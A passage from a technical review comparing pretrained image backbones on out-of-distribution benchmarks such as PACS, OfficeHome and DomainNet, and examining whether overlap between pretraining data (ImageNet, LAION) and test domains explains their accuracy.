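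| Network | Pretraining before ImageNet-1K | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | Above line, V2 | Above line, Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | ImageNet-21K, supervised | 85.9% | 77.0% | 48.9% | 0 | +6 |
| ViT-Base | ImageNet-21K, supervised | 84.5% | 74.0% | 43.2% | −1 | +4 |
| SwinV2-Base | ImageNet-21K, supervised | 87.1% | 74.4% | 37.0% | −5 | −9 |
| ViT-Base | ImageNet-1K, DINO | 83.4% | 72.7% | 36.5% | −1 | 0 |
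| ViT-Base | ImageNet-1K, MAE | 83.4% | 73.5% | 34.8% | 0 | −2 |
| ViT-Base | ImageNet-1K, MoCo v3 | 82.9% | 72.7% | 37.3% | 0 | +2 |

DINO, MAE and MoCo v3 are self-supervised methods. DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, and MAE trains one to fill in hidden parts of an image.

The first two rows agree with the survey in showing a gain on sketches and none on ImageNet-V2. The three self-supervised networks are within about two points of the line on both test sets. The ViT-Base trained only with labels was less accurate than all three on both sketches (28.0%) and ImageNet (79.2%). Extra training on the same ImageNet images therefore seems to have made the self-supervised networks better classifiers without adding much effective robustness.

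SwinV2-Base, a vision transformer that compares image patches within small windows, doesn't fit the pattern. It had the highest ImageNet accuracy in the table but fell well below the line on both shifted sets. It was pretrained on the same data as the ConvNeXt-Base, so the difference must come from something else, such as the architecture, the training recipe or how the test images were prepared.

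A CLIP ViT-Base pretrained on two billion image-text pairs was one point below the line on ImageNet-V2. Its published accuracies are 63.3% on ImageNet-Sketch and 50.2% on ImageNet-R. Nearly all the other networks did better on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-Sketch, so the two figures may have been swapped. Either way, the network is well above the line on ImageNet-Sketch, by about 22 points if the figures are correct and about 9 if they were swapped.

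### Loss of robustness during fine-tuning

The models in both comparisons had finished fine-tuning on ImageNet. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) measured robustness during fine-tuning and found that models pretrained on larger datasets had effective robustness but lost it by the time training converged. More varied pretraining data and harder examples increased effective robustness.

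This fits the trade-off that Kumar and colleagues found between linear probing and fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that the trade-off also applies to CLIP models used without fine-tuning, which are often more robust than fully fine-tuned ones but usually less accurate in-distribution. A model's position relative to the line therefore depends on when training stops.

Some of the 55 pretrained models kept some of their effective robustness after full fine-tuning, remaining far above the line on ImageNet-Sketch. Whether models keep any probably depends on the shift as well as on the length of training.

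One way to keep more of a pretrained model's robustness is to combine the original model with the fine-tuned one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues did this in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) by averaging the weights of a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning. Others average the predictions instead. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, such combinations can improve robustness, sometimes without reducing in-distribution accuracy, and can help even when the fine-tuning data are biased, because the original CLIP model never saw those data.

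Researchers cannot average a zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version when using ImageNet-1K weights on PACS, because an ImageNet ResNet-50, unlike CLIP, cannot predict the PACS classes without training on them. The nearest equivalent would be to average the network after linear probing with the same network after fine-tuning.

### Seven backbones with ImageNet-1K weights

In *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared released networks as starting weights for other tasks, which is how DomainBed uses them. They fine-tuned each network on a single domain and tested it on others. For OfficeHome and DomainNet, they fine-tuned on real-world photographs. For a third dataset, based on the CUB collection of 200 bird species, they fine-tuned on photographs and tested on paintings. The fourth was iWildCam, with 129,000 training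 images from 243 camera traps and 42,000 test images from 48 others.

For each network, they tried three learning rates with each of two optimisers and chose among the six combinations using 20% of the images from the training domain. The new last layer's learning rate was ten times that of the pretrained layers.

The table shows OOD accuracy for seven backbones with supervised ImageNet-1K weights. The OfficeHome and DomainNet figures are averages of the published scores over three and five test domains, respectively. DeiT is a vision transformer trained with a recipe designed for modest amounts of data.

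| Backbone | Parameters | OfficeHome | Bird paintings | iWildCam | DomainNet | Average of ten test domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23 million | 64.1% | 42.3% | 70.7% | 30.2% | 45.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 27 million | 64.7% | 42.5% | 74.0% | 34.6% | 48.4% |
| DeiT-S | 21 million | 67.5% | 58.0% | 73.4% | 32.2% | 49.5% |
| Swin-T | 27 million | 67.3% | 52.0% | 74.2% | 33.1% | 49.3% |
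| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 66.9% | 46.1% | 74.0% | 32.9% | 48.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 49 million | 68.6% | 43.7% | 76.2% | 36.2% | 50.7% |
| Swin-S | 48 million | 70.8% | 56.5% | 78.6% | 36.0% | 52.8% |

Swin-S averaged 7.2 points more than ResNet-50, although both were trained on the same 1.2 million labelled images. Swin-S is twice the size of ResNet-50, but it also beat ResNet-101, which is nearly as large as Swin-S, by 4.3 points. Both gaps are bigger than the differences between ERM and the best algorithms in DomainBed's averages, so comparing two papers requires a more precise description of the starting point than "ImageNet-1K weights".

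The best backbone depended on the distribution shift. On bird paintings, DeiT-S scored 15.7 points higher than ResNet-50, while ConvNeXt-T barely improved on ResNet-50. On DomainNet, ConvNeXt-T did better than DeiT-S. The overall average doesn't show this difference because DomainNet makes up half of its weight and the bird paintings only a tenth.

Fine-tuning also affected accuracy. To compare with earlier methods, Kim and colleagues copied published results for a ResNet-50 trained on OfficeHome photographs without domain adaptation. Those scores average 51.7% over the three test domains, while their own ResNet-50 reached 64.1%. The 12.4-point difference is nearly twice the gap between ResNet-50 and Swin-S on this dataset. Both ResNet-50s nominally started from the same kind of weights, so the training recipe alone can affect accuracy more than a change of backbone.

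### Larger and different pretraining data

Kim and colleagues next compared ImageNet-1K with ImageNet-22K, their name for the full ImageNet collection, as pretraining data for two backbones, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. Both backbones were more accurate on every benchmark when pretrained on ImageNet-22K. The largest reported gain was 19.8 points, for ConvNeXt-B on bird paintings.

That figure is a poor guide to the benefit of more data in general. ConvNeXts with ImageNet-1K weights had done badly on the bird paintings, so they had a lot of room to improve. The bird task also requires fine distinctions between species, and a model learns more of these from 22,000 classes than from 1,000.

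A comparison with an even larger dataset supports the second explanation. Kim and colleagues tested an EfficientNet-B7 trained on ImageNet-1K and on machine-labeled images from JFT-300M, a Google-owned collection of about 300 million images. Its gains were similar to those from ImageNet-22K on OfficeHome but smaller on birds. The researchers suggest this is because the generated labels still covered only 1,000 classes. Harun and colleagues' finding that the variety of classes matters more than the number of images is consistent with this, though it came from frozen networks.

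Pretraining on image-text data changed the ranking again. ALBEF, a model trained on several public sets of captioned images, had the highest accuracy on DomainNet, at 50.3%, compared with 45.3% for the best network pretrained on ImageNet-22K, a ConvNeXt-XL. But ALBEF weights seriously reduced accuracy on the bird paintings. General captions may rarely name a bird's species, while drawings and clipart of everyday objects are common on the web.

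These networks also outperformed specialised methods that used older backbones. On OfficeHome, ConvNeXt-XL averaged 83.5% after ordinary training on photographs alone. The best published domain-adaptation method in the comparison averaged 72.8% with a ResNet-50, even though it used unlabelled images from the test domain. On DomainNet, ALBEF reached 50.3%, against 44.8% for the best adaptation method, which used a ResNet-101, several training domains and unlabelled test-domain images. Kim and colleagues concluded that the standard ResNet with ImageNet-1K weights was outdated. They also found that changing the backbone changed which adaptation method performed best.

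They looked for a reason in the features before any fine-tuning. In a two-dimensional plot of OfficeHome images, a ResNet-50 with ImageNet-1K weights largely separated photographs from clipart, while ConvNeXt-XL and Swin-L with ImageNet-22K weights placed them together. If the two styles have similar features, a last layer trained on photographs should work better on clipart. The plot is only suggestive, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances. ALBEF's features for the two styles were only partly aligned and did not separate the classes well, yet ALBEF had the best results on DomainNet.

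### From computer graphics to photographs

Goldblum and colleagues included random starting weights in some of their OOD tests, so the gain from ImageNet-1K can be compared with the further gain from ImageNet-21K. In VisDA, the ImageNet weights are starting weights for another task. The training set has about 152,000 computer renderings of objects from 12 classes, and the test set has about 55,000 photographs of the same classes.

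| Backbone | Random weights | ImageNet-1K, supervised | ImageNet-21K, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 47.8% | not tested |
| ResNet-101 | 21.8% | 56.6% | not tested |
| ViT-Base | 22.2% | 63.6% | 65.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | not tested | 71.1% | 75.0% |

Most of the benefit of pretraining came from ImageNet-1K, whose weights added 25.7 points for ResNet-50, the backbone DomainBed uses, and 41.4 for ViT-Base. Moving from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K added only 2.1 points for ViT-Base and 3.8 for ConvNeXt-Base.

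The gains over random weights are probably larger than they would be in other settings. All the networks trained for ten epochs, or about 24,000 updates, at a learning rate of 0.001, and those starting from random weights might have needed longer training or a different learning rate. The shift from rendered fine-tuning images to photographic test images also favours ImageNet, because pretraining supplies photographs, which the fine-tuning set lacks.

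The single learning rate may have harmed some pretrained networks too. A ResNet-50 initialized with CLIP weights scored 22.0%, no better than with random weights, and a CLIP ViT-Base scored 46.1%, well below the same architecture with ImageNet-1K weights. CLIP did well on most of the other tasks, so these settings probably damaged its features. A low score in a large comparison can therefore result from either poor weights or unsuitable fine-tuning.

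Goldblum and colleagues trained networks to find cars in street scenes from a computer game and tested them on photographs of real streets. ConvNeXt-Base had a detection score of 55.5 out of 100 with ImageNet-1K weights, 52.4 with weights from the larger ImageNet-21K, and 25.5 with random weights. A ResNet-50 with ImageNet-1K weights scored 46.5 after fine-tuning and 52.4 with its backbone frozen, which fits Kumar and colleagues' theory that fine-tuning can distort good features. But ViT-Base scored only 24.6 with a frozen backbone, compared with 38.2 after fine-tuning, so the theory does not predict the better choice for every architecture.

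### Supervised and self-supervised weights

The two studies appear to disagree about whether pretraining with labels works better. Kim and colleagues found that supervised pretraining usually beat self-supervised pretraining on the same ImageNet-1K images. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that self-supervised methods were better on OOD classification when the pretraining datasets were of similar size.

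The table gives Kim and colleagues' results for ResNet-50. SwAV is a self-supervised method that groups images into clusters and trains the network to predict the cluster of one altered copy of an image from another altered copy of the same image.

| Pretraining on ImageNet-1K | OfficeHome | Bird paintings | iWildCam | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 64.1% | 42.3% | 70.7% | 30.2% |
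| MoCo | 53.7% | 37.1% | 67.9% | 28.0% |
| SwAV | 56.5% | 39.2% | 68.4% | 30.7% |
| DINO | 56.6% | 37.2% | 67.6% | 23.1% |

Supervised weights did better on three of the four datasets, and by at least 7.5 points on OfficeHome. Many OfficeHome classes, such as chairs and clocks, are also ImageNet classes, so a supervised network has already learned to recognise them from labels. But DomainNet also shares many classes with ImageNet, and SwAV was slightly ahead there.

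The results were closer for small vision transformers. DINO beat supervised pretraining on iWildCam, by 75.1% to 73.4%, and was almost equal on birds. The supervised network, DeiT-S, is listed at 58.0% on OfficeHome in the published comparison, only 1.7 points above DINO. The 58.0% is probably an error, since the same paper's results for individual OfficeHome domains average 67.5%.

The apparent disagreement largely comes from using ImageNet for both pretraining and fine-tuning. In four of Goldblum and colleagues' five OOD classification tests, ImageNet was the fine-tuning task, so the self-supervised networks learned from ImageNet labels after pretraining, while the supervised networks had only the labelled training. In the fifth test, VisDA, the self-supervised networks were never trained on ImageNet labels. The supervised ViT-Base scored 63.6% on it, compared with 60.0% for DINO, 57.2%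 for MoCo v3 and 48.9% for MAE. The supervised ResNet-50 scored 47.8%, compared with 44.2% for one pretrained with VICReg, another self-supervised method.

On this evidence, the labels help when a model starts from ImageNet weights and the task involves everyday objects. Self-supervision may still be a useful addition to supervised training. Kim and colleagues tested a large vision transformer pretrained with both on ImageNet-22K. Compared with a purely supervised one, it scored 1.9 points higher on birds, 2.0 higher on iWildCam and 1.8 higher on DomainNet, but 1.4 lower on OfficeHome.

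### Differences that vary together

Most of these comparisons cannot isolate a cause, because released networks differ in architecture, pretraining data, objective and training recipe all at once. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare all combinations fairly. SwAV, for example, was available only as a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K, so they could not test it with a ConvNeXt or with ImageNet-22K. If a ConvNeXt-XL with supervised ImageNet-22K weights beats a SwAV ResNet-50, the labels, the larger dataset or the architecture could be responsible.

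Goldblum and colleagues concede the same point and add that the groups who released the networks had put different amounts of effort into tuning them. They defend the design on the grounds that someone choosing a backbone has to choose among existing networks. That is a good reason to use the comparison for choosing a backbone, but a weak one for using it to explain why a network is robust, which is what judging the effect of ImageNet pretraining requires.

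Pairs of models with the same architecture are more informative, such as the ConvNeXt-Base networks with ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K weights, or the ResNet-50s with supervised and self-supervised weights. Even the models in these pairs may differ in augmentation or length of pretraining. To remove such differences, researchers have to pretrain the networks themselves, as Muralidharan and colleagues did, which requires compute that they would save by using released models.

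### The place of ImageNet-1K weights

Goldblum and colleagues ranked backbones across tests by their average z-score. A backbone's z-score on a test is its score minus the mean score of all the backbones on that test, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. The top three for OOD classification were a ConvNeXt-Base and a SwinV2-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21K, followed by a CLIP ViT-Base. All three were pretrained on far more images than ImageNet-1K contains.

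ImageNet-1K weights were still competitive in some settings. On VisDA, the ConvNeXt-Base with ImageNet-1K weights ranked second overall, ahead of the SwinV2-Base with ImageNet-21K weights. Two ConvNeXts with ImageNet-1K weights ranked first and second in the street-scene test. A ConvNeXt-Tiny pretrained on ImageNet-1K was the best overall among networks with fewer than 30 million parameters. The older ResNet-50 did worse in all of these comparisons, which suggests that part of DomainBed's disadvantage comes from its architecture rather than the ImageNet-1K images.

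The two studies date from 2022 and 2023, and neither includes DINOv2 or DINOv3, Meta's later self-supervised backbones. Goldblum and colleagues also excluded almost all models larger than ConvNeXt-Base, and they warned that transformers might perform best at larger sizes. *ODP-Bench* (2025) covers more recent practice, but its domain-generalisation models start from supervised, MoCo or CLIP weights. Comparing ImageNet-1K weights with current backbones would require fine-tuning DINOv2 and DINOv3 on the same domains and tuning hyperparameters separately for each backbone.

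## Tests for overlap between pretraining data and test domains

Better starting weights can raise out-of-distribution accuracy either because their features are more general or because the pretraining images already resembled the test images. Leave-one-domain-out testing cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not restrict the pretraining data.

A pretraining dataset may overlap with a test domain by containing the test images themselves, other images in the same style, or labelled photographs of the same classes. Researchers testing ImageNet weights have mostly looked for indirect signs of overlap in the accuracy of networks trained from them. Researchers studying CLIP have also searched its training data and, in one case, retrained it without the overlapping images.

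### Linear probing and fine-tuning on six benchmarks

Yu and colleagues looked for overlap by comparing linear probing with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning should normally do better if there is enough training data, because it can adapt every layer to the task. They argue that if linear probing, which keeps the backbone frozen, does as well or better on the test domain, most of the accuracy must come from the pretrained weights. They applied both methods to a ResNet-50 with supervised ImageNet weights, using ERM and DomainBed's procedure for choosing settings.

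| Dataset | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Domains where linear probing scored higher (lead in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 67.3% | 85.3% | photo (0.3) |
| VLCS | 76.0% | 77.1% | PASCAL VOC (3.7), Caltech (0.5) |
| OfficeHome | 67.9% | 65.5% | art (2.9), product (3.8), real (4.0) |
| Terra Incognita | 37.6% | 48.1% | location 38 (0.2) |
| DomainNet | 32.6% | 41.5% | real (2.9) |
| NICO++ | 74.1% | 76.1% | grass (0.6), outdoor (0.3) |

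Linear probing scored higher than fine-tuning on 10 of the 28 test domains. Nine of the ten consist of photographs, as ImageNet does, and the other is OfficeHome's art domain. But the six benchmarks have 18 photographic domains, and fine-tuning scored higher on the other nine. Linear probing's lead was also below one point on five of the ten domains. Its 0.2-point lead at camera location 38, for example, has an error margin of several points.

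Linear probing had the higher average only on OfficeHome, where it led by 2.4 points, and that result depends on how well fine-tuning went. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reported 67.5% for fine-tuning on OfficeHome in 2020, two points more than Yu and colleagues obtained. Using the older figure reduces linear probing's lead to 0.4 points.

When photographs were the hidden domain in PACS, a new last layer trained on paintings, cartoons and sketches reached 97.7% accuracy with unaltered ImageNet features. Adapting the backbone to those three domains added nothing, so the photo score is very little evidence of how well a method learns from them, whether or not leakage explains it. When sketches were the hidden domain, fine-tuning on the other three domains raised accuracy from 45.9% to 77.1%.

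### Frozen layers and distance from ImageNet

Yu and colleagues also tried settings between the two extremes. They divided the ResNet-50 into four blocks, froze the first one, two or three, and fine-tuned the rest. Accuracy on the test domain rose as they froze more blocks.

The test covered PASCAL VOC, the art and real domains of OfficeHome, and the real domain of DomainNet. Linear probing had already beaten fine-tuning on all four, so accuracy was bound to be higher with all pretrained layers frozen than with none. The test also showed that accuracy rises in steps as more layers are frozen. It doesn't show that freezing layers helps on other photographic domains, such as the camera-trap pictures.

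A further test related the lead of linear probing to the distance between a test domain and ImageNet. Yu and colleagues measured the lead as a relative gap:

gap = (linear-probing accuracy − fine-tuning accuracy) / fine-tuning accuracy

This is (64.0 − 61.1) / 61.1 = 0.047 for OfficeHome's art domain and (45.9 − 77.1) / 77.1 = −0.405 for PACS sketches.

For the distance they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers developed to compare generated images with real ones. An Inception network, normally one trained on ImageNet, turns the images of each set into features. The calculation then treats each set of features as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

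FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If one set has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the FID is 9 + 1 = 10. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of zero.

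| Test domain | FID from ImageNet | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, real | 57.0 | 0.054 |
| OfficeHome, art | 62.2 | 0.047 |
| OfficeHome, product | 78.3 | 0.051 |
| OfficeHome, clipart | 92.3 | −0.017 |
| PACS, photo | 103.8 | 0.004 |
| PACS, art painting | 128.1 | −0.167 |
| PACS, cartoon | 148.5 | −0.331 |
| PACS, sketch | 209.7 | −0.405 |

The gap falls almost steadily as the distance grows. The rank correlation is −0.95, calculated here from the eight pairs. Yu and colleagues take this trend as confirmation that linear probing wins because the test data resemble the pretraining data.

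FID is a crude measure of that resemblance. It places PACS photographs farther from ImageNet than OfficeHome clipart, although ImageNet consists of photographs. One likely reason is that FID also depends on the mix of classes, and PACS has only seven classes while OfficeHome has 65. Small samples also tend to inflate FID, and the PACS photo domain has only 1,670 images. A low FID therefore doesn't show that ImageNet contains any of the test images, or even very similar ones.

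The eight domains come from only two datasets, neither of which consists entirely of photographs. The three all-photograph datasets would be a harder test of the explanation. At camera location 43 in Terra Incognita, one of those three, linear probing reached 36.6% and fine-tuning 56.1%, a relative gap of −0.348, which is about the same as for PACS cartoons. If camera-trap pictures had a low FID from ImageNet, the relationship between FID and the gap would not hold.

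### Explanations that need no shared test data

The feature-distortion theory of Kumar and colleagues predicts the same pattern. Under this theory, linear probing has the advantage when the pretrained features are good, whatever data they came from. ImageNet features are likely to suit photographs of everyday objects better than sketches, so linear probing's lead should shrink as the test domain moves away from ImageNet. Yu and colleagues cite this work in support of their own argument, and the two accounts are compatible, but a pattern that both predict cannot confirm leakage in particular.

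The size of the training set may matter as well. OfficeHome has about 240 images per class across its four domains, while PACS has about 1,430. With so few images per class in OfficeHome, fine-tuning a whole ResNet-50 risks overfitting, which would favour linear probing on that dataset regardless of what the pretraining data contained.

Results for other architectures are more direct evidence against treating the gap as a measure of overlap. In their appendix, Yu and colleagues repeat the comparison with a smaller ResNet-18 and a larger vision transformer, both with supervised weights.

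| Backbone | PACS photo, linear probing | PACS photo, fine-tuning | PASCAL VOC, linear probing | PASCAL VOC, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 92.2% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 77.2% | 73.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.6% | 98.6% | 66.0% | 77.9% |

On both photographic domains, linear probing had its largest lead with ResNet-18 and trailed by at least 10 points with ViT-B/16. The test photographs were the same for every network, so their similarity to ImageNet did not change. Yu and colleagues concluded from the OfficeHome results that changing the architecture does not remove the effect. Linear probing also led with ViT-B/16 on that dataset (74.1% to 73.5%), but changing the architecture did remove the effect on PACS and VLCS.

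### Self-supervised weights

Changing the pretraining method had a more consistent effect. With self-supervised weights, linear probing no longer beat fine-tuning on any of the datasets that Yu and colleagues tested. They infer that these weights leak less information about the test data, because self-supervised pretraining uses the ImageNet images but not their labels. They therefore recommend self-supervised or random weights for comparing domain-generalisation methods.

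The table gives their averages for OfficeHome. SimCLR is a self-supervised method similar to MoCo.

| Backbone and weights | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 43.4% | 57.3% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo | 29.4% | 52.2% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 11.8% | 34.2% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR-v2 | 7.5% | 53.8% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 74.1% | 73.5% |
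| ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 | 61.0% | 68.0% |

Linear probing loses its lead mainly because its own accuracy falls so much. Switching from supervised to MoCo-v2 weights lowered the accuracy of linear probing by 24.5 points and that of fine-tuning by 8.2. The supervised network may have had an unfair advantage from ImageNet labels. The classes could also be harder to separate with a single layer when using MoCo-v2 features, even if the weights contain just as much information about the test domain.

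SimCLR-v2 is a clear case of the second possibility. Its linear probe scored 7.5%, but fine-tuning from the same weights reached 53.8%, within four points of MoCo-v2. A low linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that the starting weights contain little of use.

Some of the linear probes may also have had too little training. Yu and colleagues followed DomainBed's protocol for both linear probing and fine-tuning, and its learning rates suit fine-tuning. In their ImageNet experiments, Kumar and colleagues tried rates of 0.01 to 0.1 for linear probing and 0.0001 to 0.001 for fine-tuning. They describe using larger rates for linear probing as standard. Without a wider search over learning rates, it is hard to know how much of the drop comes from the features and how much from slow training.

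### Pretraining data in Kumar and colleagues' experiments

Kumar and colleagues' experiments are a useful check because linear probing won on eight of their ten test sets without supervised ImageNet weights. Five of the ten used starting weights whose pretraining data are easy to compare with the test data.

| Test data | Starting weights | Pretraining images | Lead of linear probing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
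| Living-17, new animal subtypes | MoCo-v2 | ImageNet-1K, unlabelled | 4.4 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | MoCo-v2 | ImageNet-1K, unlabelled | 2.5 |
| STL | MoCo-v2 | ImageNet-1K, unlabelled | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | MoCo-v2 | ImageNet-1K, unlabelled | −9.6 |
| FMoW, Africa and Europe | MoCo-TP | FMoW satellite images, unlabelled | 4.6 |

Living-17 and Entity-30 regroup ImageNet classes. In Living-17, a network might learn "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and be tested on brown bears and polar bears. MoCo-v2 had already been trained on ImageNet images of all four, without their labels, so the test subtypes were missing from the fine-tuning data but not from the pretraining data. This overlap is what worries Yu and colleagues, and it occurred with the kind of weights they recommend. Linear probing also did better here, so self-supervised weights don't always remove its lead.

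This fits the idea that overlap helps linear probing, but linear probing's lead on Living-17 reversed with the weaker MoCo-v1 weights. If MoCo-v1 was pretrained on the same ImageNet images, as its published version was, the overlap was unchanged and only the features were worse. A lead for linear probing therefore suggests that the frozen features suit the test data, and overlap is one possible reason they do.

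The satellite result is less certain because fine-tuning moved ahead on FMoW, by 40.2% to 37.1%, when Kumar and colleagues chose settings by OOD accuracy. They had used weights pretrained on satellite images because they expected fine-tuning might do better with ImageNet weights.

Kumar and colleagues used CLIP weights for the remaining five test sets, DomainNet and four variants of ImageNet. They note that CLIP's training data include both photographs and sketch-like images, and say they would not necessarily expect linear probing to win on DomainNet with weights from ImageNet alone. Consistent with that, fine-tuning won on five of the six domains when Yu and colleagues tested ImageNet weights on DomainNet.

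### Shared classes

If supervised weights leak information about the test domains through the ImageNet labels they were trained on, overlap in classes should matter as much as overlap in style. Shared classes are hard to count because the benchmarks use broader categories than ImageNet does.

PACS has seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. ImageNet-1K has more than 100 breeds of dog, two species of elephant, acoustic and electric guitars, and a sorrel horse, but no giraffe. It has no general class for people or houses, but it includes scuba divers and mobile homes. The number of shared classes is therefore four, five or six, depending on the matching rule.

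Accuracy by class would be a better test than a count. If the leak comes from labels, linear probing should have a larger advantage on photographs of elephants than on photographs of giraffes, because the photographs share a style but ImageNet labels only elephants. Yu and colleagues compare averages over whole domains, which can't show this difference.

### Drawings in web-scale and ImageNet data

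CLIP's training data are much broader than ImageNet, so they are more likely to overlap in style with the test domains. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination, where the pretraining data contain copies or near-copies of test images, from domain contamination, where they contain other images in the style of the test domain. A sketch of a bicycle in the pretraining data is domain contamination if the test uses a sketch of a dog.

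Some of the same researchers had addressed sample contamination in an earlier paper. They removed training images that were highly similar to images in six ImageNet test sets and found that CLIP still generalised well. But removing near-copies leaves most drawings in place. In the new paper, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the filtered collection consisted of "renditions", their term for sketches, paintings, clipart and similar images.

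They searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. Removing near-duplicates from LAION-400M left about 200 million images. To sort these by style, they labelled 19,000 of them by hand, along with 1,000 from each of 12 test sets. They classed images with fine surface texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. A third category held ambiguous images, such as collages and pictures that were mainly text.

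They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled LAION images and applied them at two confidence cut-offs. The strict cut-off accepts an image only at a confidence level where 98% of acceptances were correct on validation data. The default cut-off gives a more balanced estimate but produces more mistakes.

| Collection | Images | Renditions, strict cut-off | Renditions, default cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
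| LAION, near-duplicates removed | 199.7 million | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| The same, without images similar to test sets | 187.5 million | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet-1K training set | 1.28 million | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The 0.4% to 1.2% share in the last row amounts to roughly 5,000 to 15,000 stylised images in ImageNet-1K. PACS has 8,321 paintings, cartoons and sketches in total. A network with ImageNet-1K weights may therefore have been pretrained on about as many stylised images as PACS contains, though spread over far more classes.

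Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat the strict figure as a lower bound, which is safer for LAION than for ImageNet. At 98% precision, 2% of the accepted images are mistakes, or about 0.16% of all LAION images. If the classifier wrongly accepted the same share of all ImageNet images, mistakes would make up about 40% of the 0.4% it accepted there. The error rate on ImageNet may be lower because its photographs are less varied, but the claim that ImageNet contains "at least 5,000" such images is still too strong.

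At least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R and in DomainNet's real, clipart, painting and infograph domains also came from the opposite category (photographs among stylised images, or the reverse). Some images in a "painting" test are therefore in effect photographs, which a network pretrained on photographs can classify without any ability to generalise across styles.

### Training CLIP without drawings

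To test whether the drawings in the data caused CLIP's accuracy on drawings, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the strict cut-offs to build a collection of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. They trained one CLIP ViT-B/32 from random weights on the natural images, and others on collections of the same size that included renditions.

The table gives average accuracy after the stray images were removed from the test sets. Five of the test sets contain natural images, and seven contain renditions from DomainNet, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

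| Training images (57 million each) | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample, but slightly more accurate on natural images. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images that the natural collection lacked, so this comparison alone can't show whether the missing renditions caused the difference. The last two rows are better evidence because their training sets replace natural images with renditions and leave out ambiguous images.

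The same drop appeared with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. On most of the cleaned rendition test sets, the model trained on natural images reached about 40% of the accuracy of one trained on a random sample of the same size. All the CLIP models had similar effective robustness on shifted natural images, but the one trained without renditions had much less on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, so lower in-distribution accuracy does not fully explain the drop.

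Natural images still helped somewhat. Models trained on more of them needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP generalises across styles a little, but much less than earlier work assumed.

This experiment changes the pretraining data and keeps the architecture and training method fixed, so it is far stronger evidence for an effect of overlap than any comparison of linear probing with fine-tuning. However, it tests CLIP models without fine-tuning, and a network fine-tuned on the cartoons and paintings in PACS might learn some of what it missed in pretraining. The equivalent test for ImageNet weights would be to remove the few thousand renditions from ImageNet-1K, pretrain a ResNet-50 on the rest and fine-tune it on PACS. This would take much less compute than retraining CLIP. It would not work for the photo domain, because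 removing photographs would leave almost nothing to pretrain on.

### Similar images and image-label alignment

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked which property of a test image, measured before fine-tuning, best predicts whether a network fine-tuned on the source domains classifies the image correctly. They started from the weights of an open version of CLIP, a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M.

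The first candidate was similarity to the pretraining data. For each test image in five DomainBed datasets, Teterwak and colleagues used CLIP features to find the nearest image in LAION-400M. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two images' feature vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Exact duplicates of some test images were found in LAION. The PACS test domains were also reported to be closer to their nearest neighbours in LAION than to the source domains used for fine-tuning. The second finding is less striking than it sounds, because the comparison used only the closest matches, and a search through 400 million images will usually turn up something close.

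Similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. When Teterwak and colleagues split the test images at a similarity of 0.86, the more similar group had higher accuracy on Terra Incognita (60.6% against 42.9%), OfficeHome (86.8% against 78.3%), DomainNet (61.4% against 55.3%) and PACS (97.2% against 95.6%), but slightly lower accuracy on VLCS.

A close match in the pretraining data may not help if its caption has nothing to do with the benchmark's class. A photograph of a dog with the caption "my best friend" teaches CLIP little about the word "dog". Teterwak and colleagues therefore measured how well the model already connected each image with its correct label:

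alignment score = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

Here *f(I)* is CLIP's feature vector for the image, and *g(T)* is its vector for a text such as "A photo of a dog". The score is again a cosine similarity, but between an image and a text. Nearly all the values fall between 0 and 0.5. Teterwak and colleagues calculate the score before any fine-tuning.

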